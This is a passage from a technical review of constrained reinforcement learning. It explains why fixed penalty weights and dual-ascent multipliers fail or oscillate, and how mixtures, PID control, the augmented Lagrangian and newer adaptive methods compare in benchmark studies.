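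The monitoring robot needs randomness partly because its policy depends only on its current place. A robot with a memory could repeat the route R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2, which also gives each place a third of the time. An adaptive multiplier can serve as this memory, but only if it keeps changing while the robot works.

### Dual ascent switches between policies

Adjusting the weight during training does not remove the tie. The table below shows dual ascent on the three-policy example with a limit of 20, again assuming that training finds the best policy for each multiplier. In each case the multiplier soon starts to cycle.

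| Step size η | Multipliers in the cycle | Policies in the cycle | Average cost | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.09, 0.15, 0.12 | B, M, M | 20 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 0, 0.4, 0.2 | B, M, M | 20 | 8 |
| 0.03 | 0, 0.6 | B, A | 20 | 6 |

With the two smaller step sizes, the program chooses B in one round out of three, which matches the optimal mixture, but no single round produces that mixture. If training stops on B, the saved policy has twice the permitted cost, and if it stops on M, the policy gives up 1 unit of return. Reducing the step size brings the multiplier closer to 0.1, but the policy still jumps between M and B. With the largest step size, the multiplier overshoots so far that the program chooses A instead of M.

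Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed the same switching in the monitoring problem. They ran 1,000 rounds of ten steps each, with a step size of 0.5, and gave the robot the best policy for the current multipliers in every round. Over the last 20 rounds, its probability of staying in R1 jumped from 0 to 1 and was never the optimal 1/2. Its share of time in R1 averaged a third over the whole run, though it was not a third in any of those 20 rounds.

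They then trained a policy for 400,000 rounds by gradient steps, as practical algorithms do. The weight for R1 passed 1 at about round 382,000, but the robot had to relearn how to stay there and did not switch until about round 390,000. The weight kept rising in the meantime, so the temporary violations were larger than when the robot could switch at once.

Lu and colleagues ran a standard adaptive method for 1,000 iterations on the problem with actions X and Y, and its policies also oscillated. Ding and colleagues criticise guarantees that cover only the average of past policies, because the average can satisfy the constraints even when individual policies violate them.

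### Averaging the policies

One remedy is to save the policies from training and use them as a mixture. In the three-policy example, an engineer could save the policies from one complete cycle and let the robot pick one at random before each episode. With either of the smaller step sizes, this gives the optimal mixture.

This is harder with neural networks, because training produces a slightly different policy in each round. Averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour, so the engineer has to store the network from each round, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call impractical.

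The timing of the random choice also matters. Suppose a manufacturer randomly picks one policy for each robot before selling it. A third of the robots then follow B permanently, with an expected cost of 40, even though the average across all robots is 20. Lu and colleagues object to mixtures in safety-critical uses for this reason. Choosing again before each episode brings every robot's long-run average cost to 20, but each robot still follows B in about a third of episodes.

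### Making the multiplier an input

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose a different remedy, which continues to update the multiplier after training. It has two stages:

- During training, the program samples many combinations of state and multiplier. It trains one network, π(s, λ), to maximise the weighted reward for whichever multiplier it receives. No multiplier updates take place at this stage.
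- During use, the multiplier starts at zero. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, measures how far it is above or below each requirement, updates the multiplier by dual ascent and continues with the same network.

In the monitoring problem, the multiplier for R1 rises while the robot spends too little time there. Once the multiplier is high enough, the network sends the robot to R1 and keeps it there until the shortfall has shrunk. As long as the multiplier stays above zero, it is proportional to the accumulated shortfall, so it gives the robot the memory that its policy lacked.

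The accompanying theorem assumes that the network has learned a best policy for every multiplier, that some policy exceeds every requirement by a positive margin, that rewards are bounded, and that each round gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run performance. The agent's average over a single long run then meets every requirement with probability one. Its expected long-run return is at least

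P* − ηB²/2,

where P* is the return of the constrained optimum, η is the step size and B bounds the difference between the measured constraint reward and its requirement.

The same calculation applies to the three-policy example if each episode counts as one step. Every policy's cost is within 20 of the limit, so B = 20. With η = 0.003, the average return is at least 8 − 0.003 × 20²/2 = 7.4, and the cycle in the table achieves 8. With η = 0.03, the guaranteed average return is 2, and the cycle achieves 6. The step size does not affect whether the long-run average cost meets the limit, but a large one can reduce the return.

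Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested the method on an agent that moves around a square and must spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements. The task had no other reward to maximise, so this test supports the claim about feasibility but not the one about return.

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) extends the method to as many as 1,000 agents that share an electricity grid's capacity. Each agent keeps its own copy of the multiplier and compares it with its neighbours' copies during use. The agents met demand within the grid's capacity, at a cost within 0.2% of a central controller's. When they did not compare copies, they stayed within capacity only by postponing demand indefinitely.

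The method requires the agent to measure its cost while it works, and controls only the long-run average of that cost. In the three-policy example, the robot would still follow B in one episode out of three.

### The cosine problem

Ramirez and colleagues describe a problem in which fixed weights fail for a different reason:

minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2,

where ε is between 0 and 1. On this interval, cos x falls and sin x rises as x increases. The best choice is therefore the largest x that the constraint permits, x* = arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, x* is π/6 and cos x* is about 0.87.

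With a fixed weight w, the problem becomes to minimise

P(x) = cos x + w sin x.

The second derivative of P, −cos x − w sin x, is negative everywhere on the interval except possibly at the endpoint π/2. The graph of P therefore bends downwards throughout, so its lowest point is at an endpoint. At x = 0, P equals 1, and at x = π/2 it equals w. Any weight below 1 gives x = π/2, where sin x = 1 violates the constraint. Any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies the constraint with slack but has the worst possible objective, cos x = 1. At w = 1 the two endpoints tie, so no weight gives x*.

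Setting the derivative of P to zero at x* gives the weight w = ε/√(1 − ε²), or about 0.58 when ε = 0.5, but this weight makes x* the maximum of P on the interval. P is about 1.15 at x*, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.58 at x = π/2.

If −cos x is the return and sin x is the cost, the frontier is F(c) = −√(1 − c²). It lies below the straight line between its endpoints, so any fixed weight on the cost gives a penalized return that is maximized only at an endpoint. In the three-policy example with mixtures, however, the constrained optimum lies on a straight segment of the frontier and has the same penalized return as M and B at a weight of 0.1.

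Randomising between x = 0 and x = π/2 removes the sag. With equal probabilities, the average sine and cosine are both 0.5, and this cosine is better than the 0.87 at x*. If the limit applies to an average, as it does in a CMDP, this mixture is a valid solution. If x is a design setting that must satisfy the limit every time, the mixture is invalid, because half of its choices have a sine of 1. The average of the two values, x = π/4, also breaks the limit, since its sine is about 0.71.

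Plain dual ascent fails here too. Ramirez and colleagues report that when gradient steps update x and the multiplier together, x either oscillates around the solution or gets stuck at an endpoint, depending on ε. They reached x* after switching to PI control.

### How common these failures are with neural policies

The frontier of a CMDP cannot sag if the agent can use any policy, but it can if the agent's network can represent only some policies. The robot in the earlier example earns 1 for turning right at two junctions in a row. Suppose that turning right at the first junction now has a cost of 1, and that the robot's network cannot tell the junctions apart, so it turns right with the same probability p at each. Its return is p² and its cost is p. If the cost limit is 0.5, the best choice is p = 0.5, which gives a return of 0.25. But a fixed weight λ makes the score p² − λp, which is highest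 at p = 1 when λ is below 1 and at p = 0 when λ is above 1. As in the cosine problem, no fixed weight leads to the best choice.

A network that can distinguish the junctions can turn right half the time at the first and always at the second, which doubles the return to 0.5 at the same cost. The frontier is then a straight line, so there is a tie instead of a sag. Paternain and colleagues showed that the duality gap is small when a network can closely approximate every policy, so severe sags are unlikely with large policy networks. They are a greater concern in other areas of deep learning, where the result is often one fixed model that must meet its limit without randomising. Sags don't always occur there, however. When Ramirez and colleagues trained a neural network to use no more than half of its connections, they found a fixed weight that reached the target after some searching.

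Ties are common in problems with finitely many states, but many do little harm. Two tied policies that differ in only one of thousands of states, for example, may have almost equal costs. The problem with actions X and Y has only one state, so its tied policies never choose the same action.

Random policies are less necessary when the state varies continuously. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, proved that if no single state ever has a positive probability, a deterministic policy can match the return and costs of any random policy. For example, a robot with a random starting position could follow B from some positions and M from the others. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, consider this condition mild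 in practice because physical systems usually contain continuous noise. They caution that λ* may still fail to identify the optimal policy.

Whether a tie remains depends on how much the trade-off varies between starting positions. If B offers 0.1 extra units of return per unit of cost from every position, a weight of 0.1 still leaves a tie at all of them. If the rate varies smoothly, each weight separates the positions where B is worthwhile from those where it is not. A small change in the weight then moves the boundary only slightly, so some fixed weight can meet the limit. This more favourable case is plausible for the hazard robot because its layout changes at random between episodes.

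A fixed weight can fail even when the policy can choose actions at random, as many neural policies do. In the problem with X and Y, a network can represent probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, but with any weight other than 1, training pushes it towards always choosing the same action. At a weight of 1, all policies score the same, so the objective does not push the network away from its initial probabilities.

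Many training methods add a bonus for entropy, which measures how random the policy's choices are, and this breaks the tie. With a bonus of strength τ, the best probability of choosing X is

p = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − 1)/τ)).

Each weight now has exactly one best policy. At τ = 0.01, the strength that Lu and colleagues used in this problem, a weight of about 1.0085 produces the required probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. But the result is very sensitive to the weight. At 0.98 the agent chooses Y 12% of the time, and at 1.02 it does so 88% of the time. At τ = 0.1, the right weight is about 1.085, and if it is off by 0.02 in either direction, the agent still chooses Y between about 66% and 74% of the time. A stronger bonus therefore makes the weight easier to set, but in larger problems it also adds randomness in states where the agent would do better without it.

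Language-model training often includes a similar term, a penalty for moving away from a reference model. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024), Huang, Li and colleagues show that with this penalty, each weight has a unique best policy with an explicit formula. The optimal multiplier is also unique if some policy strictly satisfies the constraints and no constraint is redundant. They estimate this multiplier from scored sample responses before training, then train the model once with that weight fixed.

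## How adaptive multipliers converge, oscillate and are stabilised

With a limit of 10, dual ascent settled quickly in the three-policy example because training found the best policy for each multiplier before the multiplier changed again. Neural networks train far too slowly for that, so practical programs update the policy and the multiplier together. Whether the two settle depends largely on how fast each is updated.

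### The two-timescale argument

In *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, Borkar (2005) analysed a learning algorithm for CMDPs using stochastic approximation (the theory of updates based on noisy measurements) and the envelope theorem from mathematical economics. In arguments of this kind, the multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy, so the policy stays close to the best one for the current multiplier.

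Let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian at λ. A small change in λ affects D directly, and also indirectly by changing which policy is best. By the envelope theorem, the indirect effect is zero to first order, because the best policy already maximises the Lagrangian. Dual ascent therefore moves λ downhill on D, even though its formula has no term for the change of policy. D is convex because it is the maximum of many straight lines in λ, so moving downhill leads to its lowest point, λ*.

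*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) states three conditions on the step sizes of the policy and the multiplier. Each one's step sizes must sum to infinity, so that neither the policy nor the multiplier stops early. The squares of each one's step sizes must have a finite sum, so that noise averages out. The multiplier's step size divided by the policy's must approach zero. For example, step sizes of 1/k for the multiplier and 1/k^0.6 for the policy at update k meet all three conditions. After 100,000 updates, the multiplier's step size is 1% of the policy's.

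Under these conditions, and with bounded noise and stable updates, Tessler and colleagues prove that the policy and multiplier converge to a local optimum. The resulting policy is feasible if returns are bounded and every local minimum of the cost is feasible. The theorem does not guarantee convergence to the constrained optimum. They note that stronger assumptions, such as convexity, might guarantee this, but that these do not hold in practice.

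*A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) also explicitly assumes that each multiplier leads to a single policy, which changes continuously with the multiplier. The three-policy example violates this assumption because the best policy jumps from B to M at a multiplier of 0.1.

Deep reinforcement learning usually breaks the step-size conditions too. Implementations often keep the multiplier's step size constant, so the ratio never approaches zero. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that each round only partly optimises the policy, so the multiplier can drift away from λ* even if it starts there. They also point out that when the multiplier is slow enough to meet the conditions, the agent may go through many policies that violate the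 limit before the penalty takes full effect.

### One oscillation, step by step

Suppose the highest return at cost c is 0.4c − 0.004c². Without a limit, the best policy has a cost of 50. With a limit of 25, the best return is 7.5, and λ* is 0.2, the slope of the frontier at that point. In each round, the program measures the cost, updates the multiplier by dual ascent with η = 0.01, and takes one gradient step on the policy, which changes the cost by 25 × (0.4 − 0.008c − λ). The table shows a run that starts from the best unconstrained policy.

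| Round | Multiplier | Cost after the round | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50 | The policy ignores cost |
| 1 | 0.25 | 43.8 | The violation pushes the multiplier past 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 24.0 | Cost reaches the limit, with the multiplier at its peak |
| 6 | 0.30 | 12.2 | The policy is too cautious |
| 9 | 0.03 | 25.4 | Cost is back at the limit, but the multiplier is almost zero |
| 12 | 0.15 | 31.6 | The policy violates the limit again |

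The multiplier passes the correct value in round 1 but keeps rising as long as the cost exceeds the limit. By the time the cost meets the limit in round 3, the multiplier is more than twice as large as it should be. It can fall only while the cost is below the limit, so the policy has to be too cautious for several rounds to bring the multiplier back down. In round 6, the policy's return is 4.3, compared with 7.5 for the constrained optimum. The multiplier then falls too far and the cost rises above the limit again, but each swing in this example is smaller than the last.

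Dual ascent is a form of integral control, in which the correction is proportional to the accumulated error. When the two oscillate, the multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the error does, at the point where the error is zero. Stooke and colleagues found the same lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to press buttons under a cost limit of 200.

Platt and Barr analysed these dynamics in their 1987 paper *Constrained Differential Optimization*. For a single variable x, an objective f to minimise and a constraint g(x) = 0, they let x and λ change continuously. Combining the two equations of motion gives

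x″ + (f″ + λg″) x′ + α g g′ = 0,

where α is the multiplier's learning rate. On x, the primes denote rates of change over time, and on f and g they denote derivatives with respect to x. The equation resembles that of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls x towards meeting the constraint, and the bracket acts as friction. As Stooke and colleagues summarise the result, the system converges if the friction is positive, but it may oscillate on the way.

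In the worked example, the curvature of the frontier damps the multiplier's oscillations. A straight segment has no curvature to damp them, so the tied policies of the previous section can make the multiplier oscillate indefinitely.

Slowing the multiplier's updates gives damping more time to reduce oscillations. With η = 0.0004, the worked example no longer oscillates, but the cost stays above the limit throughout and takes 52 rounds to come within one unit of it.

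### PID updates

Stooke and colleagues replace dual ascent with PID control, one of the most widely used methods in control engineering. In each round, the program computes

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂),

where K_P, K_I and K_D are constants called gains. The three terms are:

- **Proportional:** Δ = J_C − d is the current violation. This term raises the multiplier as soon as a violation appears and lowers it as the violation shrinks.
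- **Integral:** I is the accumulated violation. The program adds Δ to it in every round but never lets it fall below zero. With K_P = K_D = 0, only this term remains, and the rule is dual ascent with step size K_I.
- **Derivative:** ∂ is the increase in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. This term can raise the multiplier before the cost reaches the limit, and it does not slow down a fall in cost.

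Adding a proportional gain of 0.02 to the worked example, with K_I = 0.01 as before, removes most of the oscillation. The multiplier jumps to 0.75 in the first round, which cuts the cost from 50 to 31.3. By round 3 the multiplier has fallen to 0.28, whereas under dual ascent it peaked at 0.53 in that round. The cost drops below the limit in round 2, never goes lower than 22.1, and stays within one unit of the limit from round 7 onward.

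The proportional term alone cannot hold the cost at the limit, because the term is zero there. With K_P = 0.02 and no integral term, the cost in the example settles at 32.1, where the violation is just large enough to sustain the penalty. The integral term supplies the penalty weight that is still needed once the violation is gone.

Stooke and colleagues tested these updates with PPO in Safety Gym, where dual ascent had produced oscillations or slow overshoot in most environments. They varied K_I over several orders of magnitude in a navigation task with a four-legged robot and a limit of 50. Under dual ascent, raising K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but eventually reduced the return. At a high K_I, the multiplier swung between extremes, which left the agent little opportunity to learn from its reward.

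With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most oscillations shrank to the level of the noise for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high for K_I below 0.1. Across four environments, PI control also reduced the total violation during training over a wide range of K_I. Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot in a task with a limit of 200.

To help keep learning stable, the implementation divides the penalised objective by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier does not make the policy update too large. It also smooths the proportional and derivative terms, because both respond directly to noisy cost estimates.

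### PI control and the augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian method dates from 1969 and adds a squared penalty to the ordinary Lagrangian. For a constraint that requires cost to equal the limit, the policy maximises

J_R − λ(J_C − d) − (ω/2)(J_C − d)²,

while dual ascent updates λ. A squared penalty alone always leaves some violation, as the section on exact penalties showed. Here the multiplier supplies the weight needed at the limit, so ω can remain finite.

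The gradient of this objective with respect to the policy's parameters is

∇J_R − [λ + ω(J_C − d)] ∇J_C.

The bracket is the effective weight on cost. It consists of λ, which stores the accumulated violation, and a term proportional to the current violation, so it has the same form as a PI update with K_P = ω. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that, for equality constraints, the two methods produce exactly the same sequence of solutions if their starting values match. The result holds for any optimiser that uses only gradients, including Adam, a standard choice for neural networks.

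With an inequality constraint, where cost may fall below the limit, the two methods can take different paths because they prevent negative multipliers at different points in the calculation. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that both methods still converge locally to the same solutions, provided that each constraint either has a positive multiplier or is satisfied with room to spare. With a large enough ω and small enough step sizes, these solutions include all strict local optima that meet standard regularity conditions, some of which plain dual ascent can miss.

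A larger ω also dampens oscillations, and above some threshold it eliminates them near the solution. But if ω is too large, the problem becomes ill-conditioned, which can slow convergence. The threshold depends on the unknown solution, so users still have to tune ω. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest using schedules from augmented Lagrangian methods, which raise the penalty when violations do not shrink fast enough.

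A PI controller is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian only if the policy takes exactly one gradient step per multiplier update. In the augmented Lagrangian, the effective weight changes whenever the cost changes. A PI controller holds the weight constant between updates, so any steps after the first optimise the ordinary Lagrangian.

The three-policy example with a limit of 20 shows why this matters. Among mixtures of M and B, the squared penalty makes the optimal mixture the unique best choice at λ = 0.1. But if the program finds the best policy for each weight set by a PI controller, it still gets M or B, because no single weight makes the mixture better than both. PPO normally takes many gradient steps on each batch of episodes, so the theorem does not strictly cover Stooke and colleagues' experiments. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly when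 the policy takes several steps per update.

### PI control on the cosine problem

The cosine problem, which no fixed weight solves, shows what the squared term contributes. With ε = 0.5, the solution is x* = π/6 and λ* is about 0.577. The curvature of the ordinary Lagrangian at the solution is

−cos x* − λ* sin x* ≈ −0.866 − 0.289 = −1.155.

In Platt and Barr's equation this curvature is the friction, and negative friction pushes x away from the solution.

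The squared term, (ω/2)(sin x − 0.5)², adds ω cos² x* = 0.75ω to the curvature at x*. The total is positive when

ω > 1.155/0.75 ≈ 1.54.

Above that value, x* is a stable local minimum. For a general limit ε, the threshold is 1/(1 − ε²)^1.5, which rises from about 1.02 at ε = 0.1 to about 4.63 at ε = 0.8.

A local minimum does not attract every starting point. At ε = 0.5 and ω = 2, the augmented Lagrangian is lower at the infeasible endpoint π/2 (0.54) than at x* (0.87). It is lower at x* only when ω exceeds about 4.62. A run can also get stuck at exactly π/2, because sin x is flat there and the penalty has no gradient, however large the multiplier becomes.

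Ramirez and colleagues ran PI control at eight limits from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.8, starting from x = 0.5 with a multiplier of zero. Their proportional gain was 12, well above the largest of the eight thresholds. After 1,000 iterations, PI control had found the solution and the correct multiplier at every limit. It therefore reached solutions that no fixed weight can, but the problem has only one variable and no noise.

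### Guarantees for the final policy

Engineers usually deploy the last policy from training, so they need a guarantee of last-iterate convergence, meaning that the successive policies themselves approach the optimum. Ding and colleagues proved this in 2023 for a method that adds regularisation to the Lagrangian.

The problem with actions X and Y illustrates how regularisation helps. With an entropy bonus of strength τ, the probability of Y no longer jumps at a weight of 1 but rises smoothly, at a rate of 0.21/τ near the solution. Dual ascent with full policy training then converges locally if

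η × 0.21/τ < 2.

The step size has to be below about 0.095 for τ = 0.01 and below about 0.95 for τ = 0.1, so a stronger bonus allows faster updates.

The local convergence result of Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien also concerns the final iterate. It requires the run to start close enough to a solution, and it can still hold when the ordinary Lagrangian has tied solutions. For convex problems with linear equality constraints and a unique solution, they prove convergence from any starting point, but they leave open the corresponding result for inequality constraints.

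### Disturbance-rejection control

The policy keeps changing while a PID controller regulates its cost, so gains that work early in training may be unsuitable later. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to this problem. The controller estimates the combined effect of noise, policy changes and other unknown influences on the cost, and adjusts the multiplier to cancel it. PID control is a special case of this method.

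ADRC also replaces the sudden demand to meet the limit with a target that tightens gradually. If the cost starts at 50 and is initially steady, the target after time t is

25 + 25(1 + c_r t) exp(−c_r t)

for a limit of 25. With c_r = 0.1, the target is 43.4 at t = 10 and 26.0 at t = 50. This avoids abrupt changes in the multiplier, but it deliberately tolerates violations early in training.

Zhang and colleagues report that violations during training were up to 74% less frequent and up to 89% smaller, but the improvement varies widely. When a simulated racing car had to reach a series of goals, PPO violated the limit 81% of the time with dual ascent, 72% with PID and 47% with ADRC. With TD3, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the corresponding figures were 75%, 73% and 71%.

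The controller's theory gives a lower bound on one of its gains, which the program estimates from the observed costs. Zhang and colleagues present this as a way to avoid manual tuning, but other gains still affect the results. In the racing task, raising the proportional gain from 0.01 to 1 increased PPO's violation rate from 20% to 70%. Both rates are lower than PID's 79% in the same comparison, but the higher gain loses most of the improvement. All the tests were in simulation.

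### Structural Dual Adaptation

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a new multiplier from each batch of episodes instead of adjusting the old one. Their method, SDLA, solves a small optimisation problem whose answer satisfies

λ = β(C̄ + C_w − d),

with λ restricted to a range such as 0 to 10. Here C̄ is the average cost of the batch, and C_w is a weighted average that gives more influence to episodes with high penalised returns. The constant β controls how strongly the multiplier responds. Because C_w itself depends on λ, the program finds the answer with a short numerical search.

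If every episode has the same cost c, both averages equal c and the formula becomes λ = β(2c − d). The penalty then starts once c exceeds half the limit d, well before the agent violates the constraint.

In tests with PPO, training with an ordinary adaptive multiplier exceeded the cost limit in 39% of logged updates for a simulated ant and 42% for a two-legged walker. SDLA reduced these shares to 7% and 13%. The cost was steadier even though the multiplier changed about ten times as much per update as under the ordinary method. On a swimming robot, SDLA still exceeded the limit in 27% of logged updates.

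Yu and colleagues prove that the policy and multiplier converge if the two do not respond too strongly to each other and the program uses an entropy bonus. The proof applies to tabular policies, which store separate action probabilities for every state, not to the neural networks in their experiments.

A converged policy may also leave part of its cost allowance unused. SDLA has no integral term to keep correcting the multiplier until cost meets the limit, so β affects where the policy settles. In the worked example with a limit of 25, assuming equal costs in every episode, the default β of 0.1 gives a final cost of 13.9 and a return of 4.8. Only β = 0.008 gives the constrained optimum, where the return is 7.5. Yu and colleagues likewise show that exact optimality requires matching β to the optimal multiplier, which is unknown before training.

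Their experiments were less sensitive to β than this example. On the ant task, the average final cost stayed below the limit and the return stayed between 3,086 and 3,200 as β rose from 0.1 to infinity.

### Does adaptation only replace one hyperparameter with others?

Dual ascent needs a step size, PID control needs three gains, and the newer controllers add constants of their own. An engineer who cannot choose a good penalty weight may find these no easier to choose.

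Dual ascent stops changing a positive multiplier only when the cost equals the limit, whatever the step size, and the same is true of a PI controller with a positive integral gain. The step size and gains affect whether and how quickly training reaches a solution, but not which solutions are available. Changing a fixed penalty weight usually changes the solution itself. Ramirez and colleagues base their distinction between solving the right problem poorly and solving the wrong one on this difference.

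The argument does not apply to every adaptive rule. Under purely proportional control, the cost settles above the limit by an amount that depends on the gain, and SDLA's β can shift the final cost in either direction. The final cost therefore depends on the chosen constant, as it does with a fixed weight, although the penalty still responds to the cost.

Like a fixed weight, the gains also depend on the scale of the reward. If the rewards grow tenfold, the gains must also grow tenfold to produce the same learning behaviour. Stooke and colleagues largely removed this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. In a simple navigation task, training then proceeded almost identically with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10.

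A poor setting can still leave the cost above the limit when training ends. In the worked example with a step size of 0.0004, the cost after 20 rounds is 34.6, almost 10 above the limit. If the training budget runs out at that point, the policy is infeasible, just as it would be with a fixed weight that was too small. With a step size of 0.01, stopping at round 12 gives a cost of 31.6 because the run ends on an upswing. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that having to tune damping gains for every new problem discourages people from using these methods.

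The multiplier's history can help diagnose such failures. If it is still rising when training ends, the step size may be too small or the run too short. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops rising often means no policy available to the agent can meet the limit.

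## Benchmark sweeps of the best fixed weight against adaptive multipliers

In a sweep, researchers train separate agents on a simulated robot task with each of many fixed weights, then choose the best weight. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared weights chosen this way with adaptive multipliers in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In the first version, released in October 2025, dual ascent matched or beat the best fixed weight on all four tasks. The revised version, released in March 2026 as *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, covers eight tasks, and no method was consistently best.

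### Four navigation tasks

The first version uses level 1 of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. A simple robot that can turn and drive forwards or backwards must move in a circle (Circle), reach goals (Goal), press buttons (Button) or push a box to a target (Push), while avoiding collisions or forbidden areas.

For each task, Spoor and colleagues chose 25 weights, starting at zero and ending between 2 and 8 depending on the task. They trained PPO for 10 million steps with each weight, using ten random seeds per weight. They averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training and plotted both against the weight. Their λ* is the weight at which the cost curve crosses 25. They then trained agents by dual ascent, with a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035.

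On all four tasks, return fell as the weight rose above λ*, so only weights close to λ* gave a high return within the cost limit. Dual ascent ended with the same return and cost as the best fixed weight on Circle and Goal, and with a higher return on Button and Push.

Spoor and colleagues attribute the difference to how training proceeds. With the weight fixed at λ*, the agent is cautious from the start and its return rises gradually. Dual ascent begins with almost no penalty, so the agent first learns to collect reward, and then the growing multiplier brings its cost down to the limit.

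Tessler and colleagues suggested a similar mechanism in 2018. An agent earns little reward early in training, so a large penalty can outweigh it, and the agent may learn to avoid cost without learning the task. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of first-person game tasks, maps where one agent went during training with PID control. The agent first wandered at random, then earned reward with a risky strategy, then restricted its movements, and finally earned high reward within the cost limit.

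If dual ascent earned more reward on Button and Push at the same cost, Everett's theorem implies that the fixed-weight runs had not found the best policy for their weight. The advantage would then come from easier learning, not a better objective. Training on Push had not fully converged when the runs ended, so more training might have narrowed the gap.

To separate the effect of the lenient start from that of the later adjustments, an agent could be trained without a penalty for a while and then with λ* fixed. If it did as well as dual ascent, the lenient start would account for the whole advantage.

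Spoor and colleagues also trained agents by dual ascent for six cost limits between 10 and 200, and plotted their returns and costs next to those of the fixed-weight agents, which allows comparison at equal cost. Return was almost linear in cost on all four tasks. On a straight frontier, policies with very different costs have the same penalized return at a single weight, so a small error in the weight can change the cost greatly. This may partly explain why the results depended so strongly on the weight.

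### One setting for PID control

The first version also compares dual ascent with PID control, using six seeds per method. The derivative gain was zero, so the controller was a PI controller. In the table below, the best return is the highest return on the training curve where cost was within the limit. The other columns give the share of training steps with cost above the limit, counted from when cost first reached the limit.

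| Task | Dual ascent: best return | Dual ascent: steps over limit | PI control: best return | PI control: steps over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | Never reached the limit | – |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

PI control produced a steadier multiplier on every task, but it reduced violations on only two. On Goal, its cost never fell to the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control is not a plug-and-play method.

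The PI controller may have failed on Goal because its gains made it too slow. The proportional and integral gains were both 0.0001, while the step size for dual ascent was 0.035, 350 times as large. Under the update formulas in the paper, a violation of 30 adds about 1 to the dual ascent multiplier in a single update, but only 0.003 to the controller's integral term. At that rate, the integral term needs more than 1,300 updates to reach 4. On Goal, 15 of the 25 weights in the sweep lie between 4 and 7.5, which suggests that the task needs a large multiplier.

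A proportional gain of 0.0001 also adds little damping. With equal gains, the proportional term is as large as the amount that one update adds to the integral term. Stooke and colleagues obtained most of their improvement with proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, though their rescaled gradients make the gains hard to compare directly. The steadier multiplier in the first version probably comes more from slow integral updates than from damping. Results from this one setting are therefore weak evidence of what a well-tuned PID controller could achieve.

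### What changed in the revised version

The first version's stated limitations included a narrow range of tasks and no treatment of reward scales. The revised version addresses both and makes several other changes.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 4, all navigation | 8, including walking and running robots |
| Cost limits in the main comparison | 25 | Two per task |
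| Fixed weights | 25 per task, in ranges chosen separately | 25, from 0.1 to 10 |
| Starting multiplier | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| Gradients | Not rescaled | Rescaled |
| PID settings | 1 | 1 |

The revised study has 2,480 training runs, and the sweep makes up 2,000 of them (25 weights × eight tasks × ten seeds). One sweep can serve both limits because training with a fixed weight does not use the limit.

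Eight tasks with two cost limits each give 16 settings. Among the methods whose average cost was within the limit, dual ascent had the highest return in seven settings, PID control in six and the best fixed weight in two. No method met the limit in the remaining setting.

This count favours adaptation only moderately. Two adaptive methods competed with one fixed weight, so if all three were equally good, the fixed weight should win about five of the 15 decided settings. It would win two or fewer about 8% of the time if the settings were independent, but they are not fully independent because each task appears twice. The count also doesn't measure the size of the differences, and it gives an engineer little basis for choosing between dual ascent and PID control.

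The new starting multiplier matters for the explanation in the first version, because a multiplier that starts at 0.001 gives the agent time to learn the task almost without a penalty. When it starts at 1, this lenient phase is shorter, and it may disappear on tasks where λ* is 1 or less. *SHAPO* (2026), a paper on safe exploration, lists the starting multiplier among the settings that affect the trade-off between return and cost. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), dual ascent with a starting multiplier of 1,000 kept simple robots within their limits but substantially reduced their return.

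The revised version changed the tasks, limits, starting value and gradients together, so comparing the two versions does not show which change removed the clear pattern in the first. The cause could be the new tasks, the loss of the lenient start, or the effect of rescaling on how agents learn.

### What rescaling does to a fixed weight

The rescaling method of Stooke and colleagues, which matches the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, stops the units of reward from determining the right weight. If the program recomputes the scale at every update, however, a constant λ is no longer a constant price. The effective weight on cost is

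λ × (size of the reward gradient) / (size of the cost gradient),

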